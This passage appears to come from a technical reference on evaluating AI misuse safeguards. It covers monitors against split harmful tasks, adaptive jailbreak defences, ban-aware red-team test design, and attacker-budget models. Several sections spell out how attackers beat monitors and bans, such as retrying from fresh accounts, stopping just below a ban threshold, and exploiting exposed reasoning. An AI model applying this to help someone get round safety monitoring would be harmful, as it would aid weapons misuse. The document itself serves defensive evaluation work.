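The monitor can still trade one kind of error for the other. Suppose that honest users send 10 requests for part A, 40 for part B and 200 for part C. The attacker needs all three parts, so the cheapest way to be sure of stopping the attack is to refuse everyone who asks for part A, at a cost of 10 honest requests. If the monitor tosses a coin and does this only half the time, the attack succeeds half the time, at an average cost of five. Sun and colleagues proved that no monitor can do better as long as the attacker tries once for each part and nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from the honest ones. If stopping every task in this way would cost $D$ honest requests, and the service is willing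 to refuse $B$ of them on average, the lowest possible success rate is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 honest requests for parts of 91 harmful tasks. Stopping every task would mean refusing $D = 1{,}998$ of these requests, or 17.5%. A service that refused only 1% of them would leave attackers with a success rate of about 94%.

The service can do far better if it can recognise its honest users. Suppose most people who want part A are regular customers who ask for it repeatedly from the same accounts, while the attacker uses new accounts. The monitor can then refuse the first request for part A from any unfamiliar account and serve the regular customers. With the data arranged most favourably, this policy stopped every attack and refused only about 0.8% of honest requests. When Sun and colleagues grouped the honest requests into accounts at random,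 the results fell in between, and attackers had a median success rate of 80% if the service could refuse 1% of honest requests.

### Why free retries remove the good policy

The favourable result assumes that an attacker who gets a refusal gives up on that part of the task. If the attacker can try again from another new account at no cost, the advantage soon disappears. Suppose that the kind of request most likely to work for part $i$ gets through with probability $r_i$, and that the service treats each attempt like the first. The chance of obtaining every part within $R$ attempts at each is

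$$\prod_i\left[1-(1-r_i)^R\right].$$

If an attack has three parts and each request has a 50% chance of success, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt per part and 91% of the time with five. The attacker's chance of success approaches 1 as $R$ grows, unless some $r_i$ is exactly zero. To make an $r_i$ zero, the service would have to refuse that part every time, even when honest users send requests that look the same.

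In the favourable arrangement, with a limit of 1% on refused honest requests, the lowest achievable attack success rate rose from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with sixteen. Part of this increase arises because honest users retry too. A monitor that blocks all sixteen of an attacker's attempts also refuses some honest users sixteen times, and each refusal counts towards the limit. If the service counts each refused user only once, extra attempts don't worsen this bound.

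Retries also help the attacker learn, because every reply shows which kinds of request get through. The service, however, can't tell from a refusal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who learned only from the replies had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

The important condition is that attackers lose nothing by retrying. Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to change this, including reliable linkage between attempts, payment, rate limits, and credentials that let people prove something about themselves while keeping their privacy. Bans also give attackers something to lose, provided that accounts are hard to replace.

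### The 91-task test

Sun and colleagues tested ten policies on their own set of programming tasks, which had a harmful purpose, ran only in a closed test environment and had 365 parts in total. One policy was to have no defence, and eight were detectors that a service could run, including a version of Brown and colleagues' monitor. The tenth used the researchers' own list of which request supplied which part, so it never misread a request. A policy counted as usable only if it refused at most 1% of the honest requests for the same parts and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

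On the main evaluation tasks, attackers succeeded 97.6% of the time against the best usable policy, with a single attempt at each part. On 11 groups of tasks not used to develop the defences, they succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two. The policy with the exact list could stop every attack only by refusing 22% to 25% of the honest requests for the same parts. When this policy kept a separate record for each account instead of one for the whole service, attackers who used a new account for every request always succeeded.

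TwinGate, a detector built for this problem, did no better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had reported in *TwinGate* that it caught more than 76% of harmful tasks with false positives below 0.2%, without account data. In the 91-task test, nearly all of its similarity scores were above 0.999, for both honest requests and parts of attacks, so no usable threshold could separate them. Settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The two studies share a first author, which makes the second study's criticism of the first more credible.

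The test's version of Brown and colleagues' monitor used a small model as the judge and showed it only the first 400 characters of each request, so the result doesn't refute their work. The honest requests typically opened with a long background passage, so the judge rarely saw the actual question. A stronger judge that read everything might have done better, but the policy with the exact list failed, which suggests that a stronger judge wouldn't have done well enough.

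The two tests also used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with general coding and web tasks, most of which presumably had nothing to do with any piece of an attack, so their test measures whether a monitor can pick out pieces of an attack from everyday work. Sun and colleagues had language models write honest requests for exactly the same pieces that the attacks asked for, so their test measures whether a monitor can tell an attacker from an honest person who wants the same thing. The value of these monitors against split tasks depends heavily on how often real users want the same thing as an attacker, and nobody has published that figure.

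### From split tasks to ordinary jailbreaks

The proof concerns harmful tasks split into permitted parts, and it relies largely on each part being innocent by itself. In an ordinary jailbreak attempt, the attacker asks for the same harmful answer in every version of the request. Honest users have little reason to send forty disguised requests for the same weapon. A service that finds such a cluster can block it without knowing whether the requests came from one person or forty, so the proof doesn't rule out a good defence against repeated jailbreaks. The fall from 77% to 0% against the unmodified search suggests that grouping requests can work well against such attempts.

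The argument about hidden identities does apply when the service wants to punish someone. Suppose that twenty accounts send nearly the same jailbreak on one evening. They may belong to one attacker, or to twenty curious people who copied a prompt from the same web page. Blocking the prompt is right in both cases, but adding up the flags and closing all twenty accounts as one repeat offender is right only in the first. The service can't tell the two cases apart from the text of the requests, so it needs other evidence, such as the shared payment methods and synchronised timing that Anthropic used to connect the distillation accounts.

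The argument about retries also applies here. Grouping related attempts can make each one much less likely to succeed, but the number of attempts an attacker can make still depends on the cost of each new account.

An evaluator should ask what a service does when it finds a group of similar requests. If the service only blocks them, the evaluator needs to measure how many attempts still get through. If it also passes flags from one account to another, the evaluator should ask what evidence it uses besides the wording of the requests, and the test should include unrelated testers who send the same prompt.

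### Defences that learn from earlier attempts

A service can avoid part of the problem of linking accounts by learning from a jailbreak attempt instead of tracing who made it. What it learns applies to every account, including the next one the attacker uses.

Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, proposed a defence that changes during an attack. A small language model rewrites every prompt before the main model receives it, to make harmful intent easier to recognise. When the main model refuses a prompt, the defence treats that prompt as harmful and adjusts the small model so that the main model will also refuse similar prompts. In the tests, it made these adjustments after every five prompts. In the earlier formula for stateful decisions, the small model is the stored state $S$.

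An attacker sends many prompts that are nearly alike, so learning from them with plain updates would keep pushing the small model in one direction until it handled other prompts badly. Kaneko and colleagues therefore split each update into a part that points the same way as earlier updates and a part that is new, and shrink the first part to 1% of its size. Without this step, the attack success rate on one model rose by about 11 percentage points.

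They tested the defence with up to five automated attacks on GPT-4o mini, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, all now old models. By one measure, which used the safety classifier Llama Guard to identify harmful answers, the attacks succeeded 62% to 99% of the time with no defence, 40% to 62% with the rewriting model alone, and 23% to 38% when it also learned during the test.

The effect on honest users is less clear. Kaneko and colleagues used perplexity, where lower is better, to measure how well the main model predicted good reference answers to harmless questions. GPT-4o mini's perplexity fell from 6.8 with no defence to 5.7 with rewriting, and was 5.9 with learning switched on. Perplexity doesn't measure how often the model refused honest requests. Since the defence treats every refusal as a sign of harm, a mistaken refusal could teach it to make more of them. Kaneko and colleagues mix known harmless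 examples into each update, which should reduce that risk.

Other defences learn from the attacks that succeed. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges each finished task. If the outcome was harmful, the system writes a general rule about what to check next time. For later tasks, it adds the most relevant rules to the defended model's instructions. An adaptive attack succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash, 35.2% with the best of the other defences, and 7.8% with this system.

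This system doesn't store attempts that the model refused. It would learn nothing from the user in the earlier example who fails twenty times, so attempt 21 would face the same defence as attempt 1. The system responds only after an attacker has succeeded once. That may be acceptable for faulty code or minor fraud, but it is a poor way to protect information that does its damage the first time anyone obtains it.

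*GuardrailAgent* (2026) saves prompts that its input check missed but its output check caught, so it can learn from them without a harmful answer reaching the user. It adds them to its records at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) instead retrains its classifier on prompts that look unlike its training data. It reached its best performance on new kinds of jailbreak after a median of two updates, though the hardest took 38.

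The most practical evidence comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that has updated its safety classifier mainly through a learning system since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system groups unfamiliar traffic and passes any group of at least 30 conversations to staff, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in use or noise. Staff also collect new jailbreak methods from customers, internal tests and published research. Once they confirm a threat, the system writes training examples, retrains the classifier and checks the result. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

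Which attackers a defence can affect depends on what it learns from and how soon it changes:

| Defence | What it learns from | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kaneko and colleagues | Prompts the model refused | After every five prompts |
| Le and colleagues | Attacks that succeeded | Before the next task |
| Ming and colleagues | New threats that staff confirm | After 16 to 24 hours |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Prompts caught only at the output check | At a set interval, such as weekly |

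Someone who makes twenty attempts in one evening will finish before a daily or weekly update arrives, and Le and colleagues' system changes only after an attempt has succeeded. Of these four defences, only Kaneko and colleagues' could interrupt the search before its first success. A daily update can still stop people who copy the successful prompt the following week.

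## Running a test that accounts for bans

Bans are awkward to test because they stop testers as well as attackers. If a service closes an account after every five flags, its testers will spend much of their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Their results will also vary more, because an unlucky run of flags can end a promising search. If the service exempts the testers, as in the experiments of Davies and colleagues, the search runs without interruption, but the result leaves out the effect of bans.

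Clymer and colleagues account for bans by running two tests. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but they find out each time the service would have banned them, and the evaluator adds some hours to the time they have spent. In the ban test, a separate team tries to regain access after a ban, and the time this takes determines how many hours the evaluator adds for each would-be ban. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the method and explains that the tests are separate because testing all the safeguards at once is often too difficult.

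### The main test

The main test uses a list of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the steps of a dangerous project. Testers try to get the model to answer these requests, in any order and wording, with every safeguard except bans switched on. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's result is a curve showing how many requests they got answered in a given time.

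Meanwhile, the evaluator applies the service's ban rule to each tester's flags. Suppose a tester works for 40 hours and would have lost 12 accounts, and the ban test has shown that regaining access takes 3 hours. The tester's time is then

$$40 + 12 \times 3 = 76 \text{ hours}.$$

If the bans had been real, the tester would have spent 36 of those 76 hours on replacing accounts.

After a simulated ban, the tester keeps using the same account, but a real attacker would be using a new one. The evaluator should therefore clear the account's flags and stored requests after each ban and apply any limits the service puts on new accounts. If the service also keeps a history shared by all accounts, as Blacklight does, the evaluator should leave that history in place. The evaluator should also announce each ban only when the service would have enforced it, which may not be until after an overnight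 review.

The added hours also allow time for other defences to be updated. With daily updates to the model and classifiers, as in Clymer and colleagues' example, an attacker who spent 36 hours replacing accounts would face at least one extra update. An evaluator who only adds the 36 hours at the end would miss this. Clymer and colleagues already adjust the timing of updates for a similar reason. They assume that a real attacker would benefit from at most three answers a day, but a tester who finds a jailbreak could use it on the whole list of requests in an afternoon. Their main test therefore runs an update after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

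### The ban test

In the ban test, testers look for ways past the service's identity checks. Some methods criminals could use are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long those would take. Clymer and colleagues think that one ban test is enough for each set of identity checks, and that existing studies may already contain the answer. The evaluator should still record the date of the estimate, because a service can get better at linking accounts without changing its identity checks.

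A single average replacement time can be misleading when an attacker needs many accounts. If the first replacement takes 3 hours and each later one takes 10% longer because the service has more evidence linking the accounts, twelve replacements take about 64 hours instead of 36, and the total rises from 76 hours to 104. Replacements could also get faster with practice. The testers should therefore replace several accounts in a row.

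Some testers may never regain access, and the evaluator should report these failures separately. If eight out of ten testers get back in after an average of 3 hours and the other two never do, reporting only the average leaves out the most important result, which is that the ban stopped a fifth of them completely.

The ban test should record both the hours an attacker works and the days that pass. An attacker who has to wait three days for a new account to get higher limits doesn't work for those 72 hours, and one who opened ten accounts in advance would wait only once.

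### From hours to risk

Clymer and colleagues use the total to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk of a large-scale attack by a novice, whom they define as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The central equation is

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

- $r$ is the number of harmful requests that the attacker has had answered.
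- $Q$ is the number of such requests the attacker makes per hour of work when the model has no safeguards, so $r/Q$ is the time that $r$ requests take without safeguards.
- $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, including the hours added for bans. It is a random variable, because some attackers are faster than others.
- $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance that the attacker's project succeeds after $t$ hours of work with an unprotected model.
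- $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ is the same chance when the model has its safeguards.

In this equation, safeguards delay the attacker by $E(r)$ hours but don't otherwise change the project. Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers and makes one harmful request for every four hours of work, so $Q$ is 0.25. Without safeguards, the project takes 160 hours, and we assume it then has a 10% chance of success. If getting the answers past the safeguards adds the 76 hours from the earlier example, the attacker needs 236 hours to reach the same 10%.

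The effect on risk depends on how many people would keep going for that long. The expected yearly damage is

$$R_{\text{post}} = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt,$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year, $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one, and $f_T$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. To find the risk that the AI model adds, the developer subtracts the damage expected if the model didn't exist.

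If attackers' patience followed an exponential distribution with an average of 200 hours, about 45% of them would last the 160 hours the project itself takes, 37% would last the 200 hours needed with safeguards but no bans, and 31% would last the 236 hours needed with bans. The bans nearly double the time spent on the safeguards, but they reduce the share of attackers who last long enough to finish by only about a sixth, because most of the time is spent on the project itself.

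The model counts only time, but losing an account also costs money. The hypothetical developer also reports the worst offenders to the authorities, which could deter people who would be willing to spend another three hours. An evaluator can convert these deterrents into hours, but the conversion is largely guesswork. The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. A report should therefore give the 40 hours and the 12 bans separately, so that readers can use their own estimate of how many hours a ban is worth.

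### Simulated, replayed and live bans

An evaluator can apply a ban rule to the logs of an old test instead of running a new one, or run a test with the service's real enforcement on and accept the disruption.

| Design | What happens to testers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bans | They keep access but pay a penalty for each ban | Allows a long search by testers who try to avoid bans | Depends on the estimated cost of a ban |
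| Log replay | Nothing, because the evaluator applies the rule afterwards | Cheap, and can compare many rules | The testers had no reason to avoid flags |
| Live enforcement | They lose their accounts | Tests the real system, including its delays and faults | Slow and erratic |

Replay is the most tempting option because it needs no new testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give a good example of how it could go wrong in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid outside testers to attack several versions of Anthropic's classifiers with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against the final version, testers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. It got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none of the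 testers' jailbreaks did this for all eight.

To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only attempts by people who had more than 5% of their requests blocked by the classifiers. The 198,000 attempts must therefore have raised at least 9,900 flags. If an evaluator replayed the logs with a five-flag ban, the testers would lose about 1,980 accounts. At 3 hours per account, the bans would add 5,940 hours and make the search look more than four times as hard.

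That conclusion would be wrong, because these testers had little reason to avoid flags. They had free access, and the paper describes no penalty for a blocked request. They averaged 114 attempts an hour. People who would lose their account at the fifth flag would probably have spent more time planning and sent far fewer requests.

Suppose the tester with 40 hours and 12 bans could have worked more carefully, taking 55 hours but losing only two accounts. The total would have been 61 hours instead of 76. If being careful had taken 90 hours, the tester would have done better to ignore the bans. A replay therefore generally gives an upper limit on the time a skilled attacker would need, and the true figure may be much lower. A nervous attacker might do worse, or give up after the first warning. An evaluator who cuts off each log at the first ban, and counts only the jailbreaks found by then,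 makes much the same mistake, because a careful tester would have made better use of those attempts.

Replay is more useful on logs from testers who faced a simulated ban. If they worked under a five-flag rule, replaying the logs with a limit of four or six should give a reasonable estimate, though a limit of fifty would probably have led them to behave differently. Trying nearby limits helps when a company keeps its threshold secret. Assigning testers at random to different rules, with one group facing no penalty, is better but more expensive. If the group without a penalty raised ten flags per hundred attempts and the others raised two, old logs would overstate the rate of flags about fivefold.

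Simulated bans can't show whether the real ban system works. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could create effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system. A faulty flag counter could also make a ban rule useless. It therefore makes sense to leave enforcement on for a few accounts and check that the service closes them as the rule requires. Testers need the company's written permission for this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that companies can respond to violations of their usage policies by terminating accounts or taking legal action.

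### Giving testers a reason to avoid flags

A simulated ban changes what testers do only if they care about being banned. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a flat wage plus a performance bonus, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder could gain from making the model look safe. The instructions and pay have to encourage testers to avoid the monitoring that leads to bans, as well as to get answers. In the example, the bonus should depend on the 76 hours, not the 40.

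A tester competing for tens of thousands of dollars will ignore a $5 penalty per ban, while a very large penalty would discourage risky ideas that a real attacker might try. A natural choice is the value of the time measured in the ban test. For a tester earning $100 an hour, that would be $300 per ban, or $3,600 for all twelve.

Existing bounties mostly reward answers. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the reward grew with the number of questions answered and the detail of the answers, up to $35,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that answered five biology questions from a new chat "without prompting moderation". That condition gives testers a reason to avoid flags in the final demonstration, but most of the flags that would get an attacker banned come during the search for a working prompt.

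Linking pay to hours gives testers a reason to under-report their time. Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to report how long each jailbreak took to develop, and estimated the total hours from the service's logs. An evaluator should collect both figures. Logs can't show the hours a tester spent thinking or working on another system, but they limit how far the tester can understate the time spent on the system being tested.

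### What to log and report

The evaluator should decide what to record before the test starts, because much of it can't be reconstructed later.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Every request, with the tester, account, goal, time and outcome |
| Flags | Which safeguard raised the flag, and whether it blocked the answer |
| Time of each flag | The clock time and the number of attempts so far |
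| Would-be bans | The rule, the assumed delay, and the bans in failed searches as well as successful ones |
| Accounts | How many each tester used, how old they were, and whether they were verified |
| Detector settings | Version, threshold, how long it stores requests, and when it clears them |
| Testers' knowledge | Whether they knew the ban rule, and what they saw after a flag |
| Exemptions | Which limits, bans, reviews and identity checks did not apply |
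| Hours and pay | Logged hours, reported hours, and how bans affected pay |

The time of each flag is the most useful entry for readers who want to try a different ban rule. In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, after 27 turns on average. The average makes the result more informative than the 99% flag rate alone, because it shows that the model typically did a fair amount of work before the first flag. With the full list of times, a reader could also work out how many attempts ran much longer than 27 turns before being flagged, and how far they had got by then.

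Testers should usually know at least as much about the safeguards as real attackers would, as Clymer and colleagues also recommend. If the evaluator tells testers a ban threshold that the company keeps secret, the test becomes harder for the defender, and the evaluator should mention this in the report.

Success rates per request can also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues compare classifiers by the number of serious jailbreaks per thousand attempts, because some versions received far more testing than others. The final version had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, or about 0.005 per thousand. If the threat of a ban had led testers to find the same jailbreak with 20,000 careful attempts, the rate would have been 0.05 per thousand, and the classifier would have looked ten times worse even if the search had taken just as many hours. It is therefore better to compare tests with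 different ban rules by hours, including those added for bans.

This checklist fits the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, list them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The document distinguishes safeguards within the system, such as classifiers, from those that keep attackers out altogether, which would include bans. The evidence can cover all the safeguards together or individual components, so developers can test bans separately and still follow the principles. In the first step, developers also state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, so the assumed cost of a new account belongs there.

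In practice, there is often less evidence for access controls and monitoring than for classifiers. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among the safeguards in its report on ASL-3, its standard for models that might help people make weapons. But the chapter on how well the safeguards work has sections only on classifiers and on rapid response to new jailbreaks. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds the same gap across the industry. It also recommends separate results for each major way of deploying a model.

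### Which tests disclose exemptions

When testers find no jailbreaks, readers need to know whether the service could have banned them. The classifiers explain the result if the testers were exempt from bans, but testers who risked a ban may have held back or lost access too soon.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives testers free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects jailbreaks, so the company presumably records what testers do. The rules don't state whether a tester can lose access for repeated flags. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), which pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, doesn't either.

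| Test or programme | Accounts | Could the service ban testers? |
|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | Exempt accounts | No |
| Deng and colleagues | Accounts subject to suspension on Ernie | Yes, on Ernie |
| Cunningham and colleagues | API access, later through a free copy of the model | Not stated |
| Anthropic's bounty | Accounts registered with an email address from the bounty platform | Not stated |
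| OpenAI's bounty | Applicants need an existing ChatGPT account | Not stated |

The type of account can affect the result even if nobody is banned. Anthropic can recognise its bounty testers by their email addresses, so the programme can't show how well the company would link the accounts of someone trying to hide. OpenAI's testers might be more cautious than an attacker with a disposable account if they believe their own ChatGPT accounts are at risk. Both companies could clear this up by stating in one sentence of their rules whether flags count against testers, and on which accounts.

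## Calculating how many attempts an attacker can afford

If a test logs its flags, an evaluator can measure how often an attempt succeeds and how often it raises a flag. These two rates, the ban rule and the price of an account are enough for a rough estimate of how far an attacker would get on ordinary accounts. This reference uses its own illustrative model with invented numbers. The model's assumptions are too simple to describe a real attacker, but they are easy to relax one at a time.

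### A budget counted in flags

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, fails and raises a flag with probability $f$, and otherwise fails without a flag, for example because the model refuses. A success raises no flag. The service closes an account at its $m$th flag and the attacker has $N$ accounts, so the attacker loses the last account after $mN$ flags in total.

Failures without a flag cost nothing in this model, so they drop out of the calculation. Of the remaining attempts, a share $f/(s+f)$ raise flags and the rest succeed. The attacker runs out of accounts only if the first $mN$ of these all raise flags, so

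$$P(\text{success}) = 1-\left(\frac{f}{s+f}\right)^{mN}.$$

If $s$ is 0.001, $f$ is 0.2 and $m$ is 5, the attacker has about a 2.5% chance of success with one account and 39% with twenty. An attacker with unlimited accounts would lose about 40 on average before succeeding. The earlier formula for attempts without bans gives a 99.995% chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts.

The attacker's budget is a number of flags, so the number of queries they can make depends on how often queries raise flags. In the example, an account lasts about 25 attempts because one in five raises a flag. If only one in twenty did, an account would last about 100 attempts, and the same twenty accounts would give an 86% chance of success. If every failure raised a flag, an account would last five attempts and the chance would be 9.5%.

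When $s$ is much smaller than $f$, the formula is very close to $1-e^{-mNs/f}$. Doubling the number of accounts therefore helps the attacker about as much as doubling the ban threshold or halving the flag rate. The attacker in the example needs 28 accounts for an even chance of success and 93 accounts for a 90% chance.

Researchers mostly measure attack budgets in units other than flags. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for comparing attacks at the same number of calls to the target model, and describes other work that totals the computation each attack uses. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) comes closer to a flag budget by calculating the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a fixed number of strategies, each with a fixed number of turns. An evaluator could replace strategies with accounts and turns with flags.

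Published dollar costs can also leave out lost accounts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each of several models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none were found on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper's cost formula multiplies the price of an attempt by the number of candidates tried and the number of attempts per candidate, with no term for lost accounts.

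On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 candidates worked, so an attacker would try about 16 before finding one that worked. The first round of testing used 40 requests per candidate, so those attempts would take about 635 requests. If a fifth of the requests raised flags and every fifth flag closed an account, the attacker would lose about 25 accounts. These would add about $6 to the $58 if each account cost 26 cents, the average American price of a phone verification, or $375 if each cost $15.

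### When another attempt is worth the risk

An attacker who can buy more accounts has to decide when to stop. Let $V$ be the value of a success to the attacker, $b$ the chance that the next attempt leads to a ban, $L$ the loss from a ban, and $c$ the cost of the attempt itself. The attempt gains $sV$ on average and costs $bL+c$, so it pays only if

$$sV > bL + c.$$

In the example a ban comes about once in 25 attempts, so $b$ is $f/m$, or 0.04. If a success is worth $10,000, each attempt is worth $10 on average. If $c$ is negligible, the attacker continues as long as losing an account costs less than $250. The expected loss per attempt is 80 cents if losing an account costs $20, and $40 if it costs $1,000. Calculating per account gives nearly the same threshold, since a new account offers a 2.46% chance of $10,000 and is therefore worth about $246.

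The 0.04 is an average over the life of an account. The next attempt can't cause a ban on a new account, but it has a one-in-five chance of causing one on an account with four flags. Someone who knows the threshold can therefore stop at four flags on an account they value and continue on a disposable one. If flags expire after a month, an attacker can avoid bans by raising at most four a month on each account. A success takes 200 flags on average, so at that rate it would take 50 months with one account, or two and a half with twenty.

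$V$ is the hardest of these values to estimate, and it depends partly on other services. Timm and colleagues warn that someone stopped by one model's safeguards could look for another model that helps. If Grok 4.5 gave an equally useful answer for $58, a success on a stricter service would be worth no more than $58. Each attempt on the stricter service would then be worth about 6 cents, and even $20 accounts would deter the attacker. The ban would have worked by the stopping rule, but the attacker would still get the answer from Grok 4.5. Whether an easier service exists depends on the subject. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

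### When some goals are harder than others

If $s$ is constant, the stopping rule gives the same answer at the first attempt and the thousandth. But real attempts are correlated, because some goals are harder than others. If 500 attempts at a goal have failed, it is probably one of the hard ones, so attempt 501 is less likely to succeed than the first was.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for how a probability varies, in this case from one harmful request to another. If the curve has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the success rate after a large number $n$ of attempts per request is about

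$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Once most requests have succeeded, this is nearly the same as the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their Best-of-N results.

Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Treating each request's observed success rate as exact gave an average error of 12 points. They also found that which of two attacks works better can depend on how many attempts are allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another with a single attempt but better by 15 attempts. The most dangerous attack for a service that bans people early may therefore be one that performs only moderately well in a test with many attempts.

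In the next table, $s$ still averages 0.001 but varies between goals, with $\alpha$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 399.6. These values are also invented.

| | Same $s$ for every goal | $s$ varies between goals |
|---|---|---|
| One account, about 25 attempts | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Twenty accounts, about 500 attempts | 39% | 28% |
| 10,000 attempts without bans | 99.995% | 73% |

The difference hardly matters with a single account, but each additional account adds less to the attacker's chance of success than the simple formula predicts. Breaking half the goals takes about 75 accounts per goal, compared with the formula's 28. Evaluators should report the median number of accounts lost before success, because a few almost impossible goals make the average infinite.

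Correlation also gives attackers a reason to give up. Suppose losing an account costs $100, so that each attempt has an expected loss of $4. An attacker who believed that $s$ was always 0.001 would never stop, but one who learns from failure would lower the estimate to $0.4/(400+n)$ after $n$ failures. After 600 failures and about 24 lost accounts, the estimate is 0.0004. The expected gain from another attempt is then $4, which no longer exceeds the expected loss, so the attacker stops. By then about 31% of such attackers would have succeeded.

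Attempts at the same goal can also be correlated, because many are variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues correct for this in their cost estimates. If ten working jailbreaks use nearly the same techniques, their formula counts them as little more than one, which raises the estimated cost of finding the first. Similarly, an attacker who uses up 100 flags on rewordings of one bad idea learns much less than they would from 100 independent failures.

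### Searches that carry progress between accounts

An automated search improves as it goes, and after a ban the attacker can resume it from another account without losing progress. If the search takes $Q$ queries, it uses about $fQ/m$ accounts. The chance of success then no longer rises gradually with the number of accounts. An attacker with half the accounts the search needs may not find a working jailbreak, while one with enough accounts succeeds about as often as if there were no bans.

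If 10% of the 660,000 queries in the search against Anthropic's classifiers raised flags, and every fifth flag closed an account, the search would raise 66,000 flags and use up 13,200 accounts. The 10% is an assumption, because Davies and colleagues don't give a flag rate. At 26 cents each, 13,200 accounts would cost about $3,400, ten times as much as the queries. At $15 each, they would cost $198,000.

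The length of such a search depends on how much each reply reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure this as $I$, the number of bits of information that a reply gives about whether the attack is working. They prove that an attacker who accepts a probability $\varepsilon$ of failure needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

queries. In their experiments on seven models, doubling $I$ roughly halved the queries needed, but only for attacks that used the replies to choose the next query. Across jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack, success took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred when the service also showed the probability of each token, and a few dozen when it showed the model's full reasoning.

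At the flag rate and ban threshold in the first example, a thousand queries would get 40 accounts banned, a hundred would get four banned, and a few dozen only one or two. Hiding token probabilities and reasoning can therefore make a service's existing ban rule much more effective without banning anyone sooner.

This also suggests how far off the assumed flag rate of 10% might be. If the attacker learns only whether each query raised a flag, a reply carries at most one bit of information, and only if half the queries raise flags. At a flag rate of 10% the maximum is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. An attacker who cut the rate from 10% to 1% would need nearly six times as many queries to learn the same amount, and would avoid fewer than half of the flags. The earlier figure of 1,320 accounts assumed a 1% rate and the same 660,000 queries, but a search with that rate might need more queries.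 If both searches learned as much as possible from each reply, the one with the 1% rate would need about 7,700 accounts.

### Delayed bans and linked accounts

Suppose that the service counts flags only overnight, and that the attacker makes another 100 attempts on each account after its fifth flag. The chance that a given account succeeds rises from 2.5% to about 12%, and the chance that at least one of twenty accounts succeeds rises from 39% to 92%. Having four times as many accounts would help the attacker less. Delaying bans can still be worthwhile against an attacker who learns from their timing, as it was for the image detector of Chen and colleagues, but the evaluator has to count the extra attempts that the delay allows.

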